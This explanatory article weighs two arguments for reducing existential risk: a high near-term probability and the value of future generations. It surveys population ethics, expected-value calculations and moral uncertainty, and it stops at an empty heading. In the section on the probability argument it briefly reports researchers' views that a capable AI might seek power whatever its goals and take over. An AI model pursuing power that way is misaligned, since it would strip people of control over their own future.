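# Two arguments for reducing existential risk: high probability and the value of future generations

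## What the two arguments claim

Existential risk reduction is the effort to prevent human extinction and other disasters from which humanity could never recover. It usually focuses on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who want governments, charities and individuals to do much more of this work make two arguments for it, which differ in what they count as the loss. Shulman and Thornley describe both losses in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, writing that such disasters could kill billions of people and could also end humanity or cause civilisation to collapse permanently.

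Proponents of the probability argument hold that an existential catastrophe is likely enough, and near enough, that anyone who cares about people now alive should make preventing it a priority. The blogger Scott Alexander gave a deliberately blunt version in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), writing that AI that does not share human aims "might kill you and everyone you know". One can accept this argument without holding any view about people who do not yet exist.

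Proponents of the stakes argument point out that humanity could last for a very long time, and they count all the lives that extinction would prevent as part of the damage. They hold that the total is so large that even a small reduction in the risk is worth more than almost anything else the same effort could achieve. The argument doesn't require the disaster to be likely or soon. Many people accept both this argument and the one based on high probability.

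### The terms

Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself. The definition includes lost potential because extinction alone is a poor test, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be a concern, and even that need not be a disaster if equally sentient and intelligent descendants replaced *Homo sapiens*. Some outcomes without extinction look about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level ever after, or a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to control the whole world permanently. Greaves comes close to defining an existential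 catastrophe as one that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 50% or 90%.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. A war that killed 5 billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors eventually rebuilt, even if that took ten thousand years. A permanent world dictatorship that came to power without bloodshed would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. The probability of one therefore can't be used as an estimate of the other. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000.

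Longtermism is the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has done much to spread the idea, drew this distinction in his reply to Alexander's post and said he prefers to promote the weaker claim because he is more confident of it. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest defence of the strong version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, where they argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. "Far" can mean anything beyond the next hundred years. The stakes argument is one of several applications of longtermism. A longtermist may also work to improve a future that will happen anyway, for instance by keeping bad values from becoming permanent.

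Whether to count people who have not been born depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. On the total view, an outcome is better, other things equal, the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. It follows almost automatically that premature extinction would be enormously bad. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, and never coming into existence is not worse for anyone. Most such views give little or no weight to creating happy people. Killing 8 billion people is still wrong on these views, but, as Greaves notes, it is much less clear how much worse extinction is than those deaths alone.

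This disagreement affects the definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves uses premature extinction as the standard for "about as bad", and she points out that this only works if premature extinction is enormously bad. Anyone who doubts that will need a different standard.

The last term, expected value, is the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. A rescue that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise has no effect has an expected value of 10 lives saved.

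### The sum behind both arguments

Both arguments use the same multiplication:

expected benefit = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × what the catastrophe would destroy

If the world has 8 billion people and a programme cuts this century's risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, then the programme saves 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. This is an upper bound because it assumes that all 8 billion would still be alive when the disaster came, and over a century most of them will die of other causes.

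Suppose we also count future people, and that there would be 10^16 of them, a number Bostrom has used for a humanity that never leaves Earth. The same programme then saves 0.001 × 10^16 = 10^13 lives, or 10 trillion. That is more than a million times as many as when we count only people alive today.

The level of risk at the start appears nowhere in this sum. Once the absolute reduction is fixed, it makes no difference whether the danger was large or small to begin with:

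| Risk before | Risk after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Present lives saved (at most) | Lives saved, counting 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.9% | 0.1 points | 0.5% | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| 2% | 1.9% | 0.1 points | 5% | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 50% | 8 million | 10 trillion |

Whether a risk deserves attention depends partly on how much we can reduce it. A simple reading of the probability argument misses this, because it says a risk deserves attention because it is high. A 0.2% risk that a cheap measure would halve is a much better target than a 20% risk that nobody can reduce.

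High probability still matters, partly because large risks may be easier to reduce. The absolute reduction is the starting risk multiplied by the fraction of it that an action removes. If a research effort removes 1% of whichever risk it addresses, it takes 0.2 percentage points off a 20% risk but only 0.002 points off a 0.2% risk, a hundredfold difference in lives saved. And no programme can take 0.1 points off a risk of 0.05%. But the same effort may not remove the same fraction of every risk, since some risks may be high because they are hard to reduce.

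A high probability also makes extinction a threat to people alive today. If extinction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century, someone reading about it now is very unlikely to die of it. If the chance is 1 in 5 and the danger falls in the next few decades, it becomes one of the more likely ways for that reader to die, along with cancer and car accidents. The argument then doesn't have to appeal to concern for strangers in the distant future, which is why Alexander prefers it when he talks to non-philosophers.

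The table's figure of 10^16 future people is a simplification because it assumes that humanity will survive later dangers as well as this one. If the risk stays high century after century, those people will probably never exist. The philosopher David Thorstad has built models in which high risk lowers the value of preventing any one catastrophe.

### Level of risk, possible reduction and one person's share

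People who argue about existential risk often confuse three quantities: how likely an existential catastrophe is, how much society could reduce that likelihood, and how much difference one more person or grant would make.

The level of risk is a forecast. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and get a chance of at least 17% that one of these causes a global catastrophe in the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. How far society could reduce that risk is a separate question, which depends on what the available measures cost and how well they work. If an asteroid were certain to hit Earth and no rocket could deflect it, the risk would be 100%, but society could do nothing to reduce it.

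One person's share is smaller still, usually by many orders of magnitude. If the programme in the example employs 100,000 people, each cuts the risk by an average of 1 in 100 million, which is worth at most 80 present lives. That is a great deal for one career, but a donor could match it with about $320,000, since Greaves and MacAskill estimate that antimalarial bednets save a life for around $4,000. Counting the 10^16 future people raises the average share to 100 million lives, far more than any donor to bednets could save. If the most useful work gets done first, the last person to join contributes less than the average.

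The journalist Matthew Yglesias described this gap in his own case in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022). He takes the risk from AI seriously and says he does almost everything he can about it, which amounts to a few columns, because writing more would be tedious and help nobody. AI is among his priorities by one measure, but by another he is "barely doing anything". He gives 10% of his subscription revenue to global health, where an extra dollar still helps. A person can therefore believe the risk is very high and, without contradiction, spend most of their effort elsewhere.

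*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* (2025), a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good), argues that nobody needs longtermism to see existential risk as a top problem. It still gives longtermism a supporting role, because someone with a small chance of reducing the risk by a minute amount may well wonder why they shouldn't work for an ordinary charity instead, and the value of future generations gives them an answer. The question is less pressing for a government that can reduce the risk by a measurable amount. For a related reason, Greaves and MacAskill first make their argument for a society deciding how to spend its money, and then extend it to individuals.

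### How far the labels "empirical" and "philosophical" fit

People often call the first argument empirical and the second philosophical. Yglesias explains the idea most clearly. Suppose someone investigating a bednet programme discovered a new malaria parasite that was very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now living. The important task would be to convince others that the parasite was real, and hardly anyone would need a moral theory as well. He argues that the same is true of AI. The contentious claim is that current research could well kill everyone within a few decades, and "we should try hard to stop that" adds no further controversy.

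That is right for the case he describes, in which extinction is likely and the only issue is whether to care. It becomes less right as the probability falls, or as "important" turns into "more important than the alternatives". A priority is a comparison, and comparing deaths with other losses takes a moral premise. One of Alexander's own examples brings this out. He imagines a choice between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is 10% as bad as death, both options are worth the equivalent of 100 million lives, and a person who counts only the present generation has no reason to prefer either. Make poverty 20% as bad as death and the poverty programme wins. At 5% the prevention of war wins. No fact about nuclear weapons settles which of these weights is correct. (Alexander doubts that such choices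 come up in practice, because nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain.)

Some people believe human extinction would be a net gain because of what humans do to other species. They could accept every forecast in the probability argument and still reject its conclusion. The argument therefore does have moral premises, which are easy to overlook because most people share them.

The stakes argument depends heavily on factual claims. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, set out the standard longtermist case in three steps: people in the distant future matter morally, there may be vast numbers of them, and we can sometimes predictably affect how the distant future goes. The first step is purely moral, and the other two are claims about the world. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, state the moral step as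 the claim that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. To conclude from this that extinction is bad, one must add that it is good for more happy people to exist, which the total view implies but most person-affecting views do not.

The size of the future can at least be roughly calculated. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper starts from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years in which Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives per century. That gives 10^14 expected future people, a hundred times fewer than in the worked example. The number of lives the programme saves in expectation then falls from 10 trillion to 100 billion, which is still more than ten thousand times its benefit to people now alive. Only an enormous error in the size of the future would change the ranking, at least for someone willing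 to go by expected value when the probabilities are this small.

The premise that we can influence the future is the weaker of the two factual premises. Schmidt and Barrett observe that extinction is the easiest case for it, because extinction would almost certainly last forever, so the effect of preventing it would not fade within a generation or two. But they add that even in this case, a benefit on the scale of millions of years seems to require the time of perils hypothesis, the controversial claim that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next century or so. Someone committed to the total view who rejected this hypothesis could find the case for preventing extinction much weaker than the figure of 10 trillion suggests.

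## The argument from future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped modern population ethics, made the case by comparing three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone

The second outcome is worse than the first, and the third is worse than the second. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. Counted in deaths, the difference between peace and the 99% war is far greater. With today's population of 8 billion, that war would kill 7.92 billion people, and extinction would kill another 80 million. Parfit thought most people would answer this way and that they would be wrong.

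*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes Parfit's reason in full. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 80 million people survive a catastrophe and rebuild, nearly all of civilised history is still to come, but if no one survives, it is over. If that possible history took up one day, the part so far would take up a fraction of a second.

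The comparison depends on the survivors recovering. If a war that killed 99% of people left humanity at subsistence level for good, it would already cause most of the loss that extinction would, so the difference between peace and that war would be greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

Parfit's reason also leaves open what makes the lost history valuable, though he mentioned two answers. Utilitarians point to the happiness that future people would have enjoyed, and others point to science, art and progress towards a just world. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) calls the appeal to future happy lives the most common argument among people who want to make avoiding extinction a global priority. It connects the argument with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who called the end of humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

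Not everyone agrees that extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) divides the field into three camps. People who hold equivalence views think extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, so a painless and voluntary end would be no tragedy. People who hold further-loss views, as Parfit did, think something more is lost. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us.

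### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom put numbers on the further loss. He supposed that Earth could support at least 1 billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. He then considered a minute reduction in existential risk, one millionth of one percentage point:

0.000001 × 0.01 = 10^-8, or 1 in 100 million

10^-8 × 10^16 lives = 10^8 lives, or 100 million

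The reduction is therefore worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

This was Bostrom's lowest estimate. If future minds run on computers and spread through the reachable universe, he estimated that there could be at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth 10^30 lives. (Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which is far less than his figures imply.) He concluded that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind. As a rule of thumb, he proposed "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", defined as any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

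The argument is weakest where it moves from how many people could live to how many would. Earth may have room for 10^16 more people, but a humanity that avoids one disaster may die out in the next, or may choose to have fewer children. If avoiding the disaster gives humanity only a 1% chance of reaching 10^16 lives, and otherwise adds no lives, the tiny reduction in risk is worth 1 million lives, which is equal to the alternative instead of 100 times better.

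Bostrom also assumed that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or on whether the person already exists. He called this the simplest case and said that one could relax the assumptions.

### Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill use expected rather than possible numbers of people, and they compare the result with the best rival use of the money. Their thesis is that in the most important decisions we face, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years. Their case comes down to four premises:

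1. The expected number of future people is vast.
2. Their well-being matters as much as ours, and more good lives make the world better.
3. Some present actions change the far future in a direction we can predict.
4. The best of those actions do far more expected good than the best ways of helping people in the near future.

For the size of the future they take six scenarios from a researcher named Newberry:

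| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

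The scenarios with the most people account for most of the expected number of future lives. A 0.01% probability that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives by itself, while a 50% chance that nobody will live after us only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate and consider it conservative. They don't want their case to rest entirely on small probabilities of space settlement, so they repeat every calculation with 10^18 and with 10^14, which leaves out both space settlement and digital minds.

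Even the estimate of 10^14 future lives could be too high. It assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years, but Greaves and MacAskill mention a conjecture that the population will peak around 2100 and then shrink indefinitely, because people in richer societies have fewer children. Alexandrie, summarising a chapter co-authored with Maya Eden for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), also stresses that the case for preventing extinction depends on an assumption about the global population.

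One objection to the third premise is that the effects of our actions fade with time. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept it for some decisions. They reply that some states are persistent, meaning the world tends to stay in them once it enters them. Extinction is one such state, and survival is another if humanity's expected lifespan is long, so changing the probability of extinction has an effect that doesn't fade.

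Another worry is that we know too little about the far future to influence it deliberately. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. They answer that such ignorance should change our probabilities but doesn't make expected value useless, and that work on safety is still more likely to succeed than to backfire. This is convincing for an asteroid survey, but less so for work that acts through governments and companies, whose reactions are harder to foresee.

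Assessing the fourth premise requires cost estimates. The table below gives expected lives saved per $100 for each estimate of the future population. Bednets, the benchmark for helping people now, save 0.025 lives per $100.

| Use of the money | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Spaceguard Survey of asteroids, to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
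| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With 10^24 or 10^18 future people, everything in the table beats bednets. With 10^14, only AI work and the Spaceguard Survey do, by factors of 4,000 and two respectively. NASA has already carried out the survey, so anyone who sets aside space settlement and digital minds has to base the argument on AI work.

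The AI figure also has the least evidence behind it. For asteroids, Greaves and MacAskill started from known costs ($71 million for the survey) and an estimated collision rate, but they had to assume that an impact by an object 10 km across would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and that preparation would remove 5% of that risk. For pandemics, they averaged published estimates to get a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction this century, and assumed that $250 billion of health spending would cut that chance by 1%. For AI, they assumed that the risk of catastrophe over the century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. They say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates.

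A factor of 4,000 leaves a lot of room for error, but sufficiently pessimistic assumptions can still eliminate that margin. Greaves and MacAskill give an example with 10^14 future people, an AI risk of 0.001%, and $1 billion removing 0.001% of that risk. On these assumptions, $100 saves only 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that others disagree. They list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case, along with our ignorance of the far future and the worry that acting on tiny probabilities is fanatical.

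The figures also apply only to additional spending, in a world that in 2021 spent very little on these problems. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that their conclusion would hold if society already devoted 10% of its income to these problems. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney therefore use "minimal" for the version of longtermism that the standard arguments establish. They reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive version is true.

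The argument so far concerns which outcomes are better, not what we ought to do. To connect the two, Greaves and MacAskill add the principle that when the stakes are very high, one ought to choose an option close to the best if doing so requires only a fairly minor personal sacrifice and violates no serious moral constraint. Some philosophers reply that tiny expected benefits to many people don't add up to an obligation. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the case of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. He would make almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, but he may well have a duty to enlist. They concede that such examples differ from theirs in one respect, because the soldier doesn't pass up a chance to save many identifiable people.

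### Whether creating happy people is good

The second premise contains two claims, that future well-being counts as much as present well-being and that it is good to add happy lives. The first is less controversial, at least among philosophers. If we discounted well-being by 1% for every year of delay, a stable population that lasted forever would count for only about as much as one that lasted a century without discounting. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount like this would defeat their argument. They report that moral philosophers almost universally reject such discounting, though in one survey of economists who study the subject, only 38% did.

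Whether it is good to add happy lives is much more contentious. On a person-affecting view, people who are never born lose nothing, so premature extinction is at worst neutral apart from the harm to people who are alive when it happens. Most of us reason this way about ordinary families, and don't think that a couple who decide against having a child have deprived someone of a life.

The best reply is that this idea is hard to state without absurd results. Suppose that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that creating someone with a well-being of 5 and creating the same person with a well-being of 6 would then each be exactly as good as creating nobody. The two options would therefore be equally good, although the second is plainly better for that person. To keep the neutrality of extra lives, people who support it say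 that a world with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor equally good as the world without them.

People who think that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad usually add that creating a miserable person is bad. This combination is called the procreation asymmetry, and many people find it intuitive. But it seems to imply that extinction would be good. Some of the billions of future people will be miserable, and if their misery counts against the future while everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, it would be better if nobody were born.

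Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this doesn't follow. The inference assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad, and people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to reject that assumption. He uses small cases adapted from Broome, in which the numbers stand for lifetime well-being:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
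|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

C is better than B, because the same two people exist and C has more well-being, shared equally. B isn't worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. So C can't be worse than A. Yet Afryea has one unit less well-being in C than in A, and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Beom-seok, so his existence has cancelled out her loss. Many happy lives could cancel out a few miserable ones in the same way, in which case the asymmetry gives no reason to welcome extinction.

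Happy lives can also cancel out good things. E is better than D, and E isn't better than A, so D can't be better than A, even though Afryea gains a unit in D. If someone accepts the asymmetry but wants humanity to continue for some other reason, such as the value of its art, adding billions of neutral lives may cancel that reason as well.

Johann Frick defends the asymmetry by treating well-being as conditionally valuable. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he holds that how well people do matters only if they exist, which gives us no reason to create them so that they will do well. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns likewise denies that the absence of happy future people is part of why causing extinction is wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek object that both assume people who never exist cannot be harmed and so have no claim to be brought into existence.

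The stakes argument requires more than giving up neutrality. Broome gives it up but still doesn't claim to know that the absence of future people would be bad, because he doesn't know how good a life must be before adding it improves the world. On critical-level views, that threshold is higher than the point at which a life is worth living for the person who lives it, and each life contributes its well-being minus the threshold. For a given average well-being, the number of people then affects the size of the total value but not whether it is positive or negative. If 10^14 people have an average well-being of 10, the total view values their existence at 10^15. A threshold of 4 reduces that value to 6 × 10^14. A threshold of 12 reduces it to −2 × 10^14, which means that adding these people makes the world worse even though their lives are worth living.

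Greaves and MacAskill have a fallback argument that doesn't depend on the value of adding people. Some AI catastrophes would leave a huge population in existence, for instance under a dictator who hands permanent control to a superintelligent system. Preventing such a catastrophe would improve future people's lives rather than increase their number, and most views in population ethics count that as good. The exceptions are strict person-affecting views on which one can't compare outcomes containing different people at all. Those views are hard to accept because climate policy also changes who will be born, so they imply that we can't say severe warming makes the future worse.

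The fallback defends longtermism and the case for preventing that kind of existential catastrophe, but it does not support the claim that extinction is terrible because of the people who would never live. A person-affecting longtermist could consistently work hard to prevent a permanent AI dictatorship while counting only present lives when deciding how much to spend on preventing asteroid impacts.

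### Whether the future would be good

Even on the total view, extinction is a loss only if the future would contain more good than bad. Parfit returned to this question late in life and leaned towards optimism, writing that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Mogensen observes that this is much weaker than saying they will.

Some pessimists think that no life is worth starting. David Benatar argues that it is always better never to be born, because pain is bad for the person who suffers it, while missing out on pleasure is no loss to someone who never exists. Mogensen objects that this conflicts with Benatar's own view that a life of mild pleasure and no pain is no worse than never existing. A life with much greater pleasure and one brief, minor pain seems better than that life, so it can't be worse than never existing, unless it is always a mistake to accept some pain for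 the sake of greater happiness later.

Others give suffering priority over everything else. Knutsson praises a theory by the philosopher Wolf that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain, and considers anything else only to break ties. Such a view can make extinction look attractive. The standard objection, which R. N. Smart raised in 1958, is that the view implies that someone who painlessly killed all of us would be doing good. But human extinction alone wouldn't necessarily reduce misery, since wild animals would go on suffering without us.

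Animals create the hardest problem for people who accept the total view. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and many people believe these birds' lives are not worth living. If so, each year of human civilisation adds billions of bad lives, which human happiness has to outweigh. In one international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84% of people called themselves very or quite happy, but there are far fewer people than chickens. Wild animals also affect the total. Land vertebrates declined by an average of 28% over forty years, which counts against humanity if their lives were good and in its favour if they were mostly short and painful. Biologists and philosophers disagree about which is true.

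The best reply to the pessimist is that humanity can change. People abolished legal slavery, and their descendants may abolish factory farming or replace it with something cheaper. If humanity survives, a later generation could also correct our mistakes, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This reply has some force, but it depends on later generations having both the power and the will to do better, which the pessimist doubts. Ord is careful to describe his optimistic picture of humanity's future as "potential, not prophecy". It makes sense to count the 10^14 or 10^24 lives as benefits only if one thinks the good outcomes outweigh the bad ones on average.

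### How far moral uncertainty helps

Few people are certain about population ethics. One common proposal is to weigh each moral theory by how likely one thinks it is to be true, just as one weighs possible outcomes by their probability. Suppose someone is 99% confident that only people alive now matter and 1% confident in the total view. With 10^14 future people, Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI work falls from 100 lives per $100 to 1, which is still forty times the figure for bednets. Bednets would do better only if confidence in the total view fell below 1 in 4,000. Greaves and Ord showed in 2017 that this result is general. As the number of lives at stake grows, the method pushes people towards the choices that are best on total and critical-level views, even if they find those views improbable.

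Moral uncertainty helps defend the stakes argument against people who think extra lives are neutral, but it helps much less against people who think the future would be bad. Someone who gives 1% credence to the total view, and 2% to a view on which the future is as bad as the total view makes it good, should by the same reasoning regard survival as a loss. The conclusion depends on the balance between the optimistic and pessimistic views, and if the future population is large enough, a small difference between them can determine it.

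The method also assumes that we can measure the importance of lives on one scale across different theories, and there is no agreed way to do this. Some philosophers reject the whole approach and hold that moral uncertainty has no bearing on what we ought to do. Ord makes a simpler point. Protecting the future when we had no duty to would waste some money, but neglecting it when we did have a duty would be a mistake that nobody could put right. That is a good reason to spend something on prevention, though it doesn't determine how much.

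### Reasons that don't depend on the number of future lives

Extinction can be worse than the deaths it involves even if adding happy people has no value. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord borrows an idea from the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. We inherited farming, medicine, science and law from people we can never benefit in return, and Ord suggests that we meet our obligation to them by passing these things on. Earlier generations also began projects too large for one lifetime, such as understanding the universe or building a just society, and we would fail those generations too if we let humanity end. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had a similar idea earlier. He thought that extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. *Unfinished Business*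 develops this into a view that doesn't depend on how much well-being is lost.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that the meaning of our lives depends more than we realise on other people living after us. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. In another case, everyone becomes infertile and humanity slowly dies out without anyone being killed. He expects that most of us would be deeply distressed, and that cancer research, political reform and much else would come to seem pointless. A person-affecting theorist can accept this argument, since the harm falls on people who already exist. However, Scheffler's evidence is a prediction about how people would react, and a sudden extinction that nobody foresaw would not cause this despair.

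Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a species or a language may be. When something lasting has this kind of value, the right response is to preserve it. Someone who cherishes a language wants it to survive, but needn't want as many speakers as possible. Frick can therefore reject the idea that we should create people for the sake of their happiness and still hold that we have moral reasons to keep humanity going. He leaves open what exactly has to survive, and *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the meaning of the word, discusses this difficulty. Mogensen argues that the importance of conserving valuable things is a weaker reason to ensure human survival than defenders of this approach have claimed.

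None of these reasons grows in proportion to the size of the future. The debt to past generations that Ord describes is the same whether 10^14 or 10^24 people could follow us, and the projects Scheffler describes may need only a few generations of successors. Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, and that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it.

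These writers can therefore explain why extinction is especially bad, but they can't say how much a small reduction in risk is worth. They don't settle Parfit's question either. The step from peace to the 99% war kills 7.84 billion more people than the step from that war to extinction, so the second step is worse only if the further loss it brings is worth more than 7.84 billion lives. Frick expressly declines to say how weighty his reasons are.

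The same gap appears when we compare ways to spend money. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts existential risk by 1 in 100,000, and that $1 billion spent on bednets saves 250,000 people. For the two to be equally good, an existential catastrophe must be as bad as 25 billion deaths. The 8 billion people alive today account for less than a third of that. The other 17 billion would have to come from our debt to the past, the meaning of our projects and the value of humanity itself. Ord, Scheffler and Frick don't offer a way to estimate how many lives these are worth, even to within a factor of a thousand.

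## The argument from high probability

Supporters of the probability argument think the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act, so they don't have to say what humanity's heritage is worth or what the world loses when people are never born.

### What its supporters claim

Scott Alexander relied on a forecast of when very capable AI would arrive when he wrote in 2022 that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 10% chance by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052, of transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most people under 50 could expect to live to see transformative AI. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander makes the same point about pandemics and nuclear war. The projects supported by longtermist funds in these fields mostly aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to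 30 years, so they protect people alive now as well as later generations.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave the argument its most exact form two years into the COVID-19 pandemic. Nanda, in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, a post addressed to effective altruists ("EA" for short), rests the case on two claims and thinks one has to justify at least one of them:

- AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime.
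- Biological risks, chiefly engineered pandemics, have at least a 0.1% chance of doing so.

With 8 billion people alive, these probabilities come to as many as 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. Nanda is sceptical of the total view, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, and doesn't really consider himself a longtermist. He thinks these disagreements with other effective altruists hardly affect what he should do.

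Nanda's case for the AI claim starts from the human brain. Evolution produced it through a very inefficient process, so engineers can probably match it and go further. An AI system that is more capable than people, can plan, and understands how power works may have reason to seek power whatever its goals are, and nobody knows how to specify those goals reliably. Gorillas survive only because humans want them to, and Nanda thinks we could end up in their position. He isn't certain of any of this, but he finds it plausible enough to accept a risk of at least 1%, and his own best guess was 10–20%. In September 2026, by then at Google DeepMind, he put the risk at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

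Nanda supports the biological claim by asking readers to imagine COVID-19 with the 30% death rate of smallpox. Laboratories already try to make dangerous viruses spread more easily between people, and not every company that makes DNA to order would refuse to print smallpox. He calls 0.1% "a reasonable lower bound" and admits that he has thought much less about pandemics than about AI.

The two thresholds are therefore the lowest probabilities that Nanda finds believable. He didn't derive them by working out how high a risk must be before preventing it beats other ways of helping people, and he doesn't show that 0.9% would be too low for AI. He does point out that even people who reject expected value as a rule for decisions want bridges and planes to have far less than a 0.1% chance of failure. But engineers know how to make a bridge safe at a price people will pay, and nobody yet knows how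 to do the same for AI.

Matthew Yglesias argues from a much higher probability. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, he reports that Cotra had brought her median date for transformative AI forward from 2050 to 2040, and that she thought current research would probably lead to an AI takeover unless people took specific countermeasures. If she is right, he writes, it matters to everyone, even someone who cares only about their own family or only about fish.

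Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, also relies on the risk being high. In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good*, he says he is convinced that risks such as advanced AI are important mostly because they are "really, really big and really, really neglected". He would be less convinced that people should work on them if they were very small. If he had $1 billion and only the philosophical case for future lives to go on, he would spend some of it on reducing existential risk, but probably not most.

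In his reply to Alexander, William MacAskill pointed out that if AI progress slowed and the near-term risk turned out to be low, people who had joined the cause only because of that risk would move on to something else. They would be right to do so by their own standards. The strength of their case at any time depends on how good the estimates are.

### The published estimates

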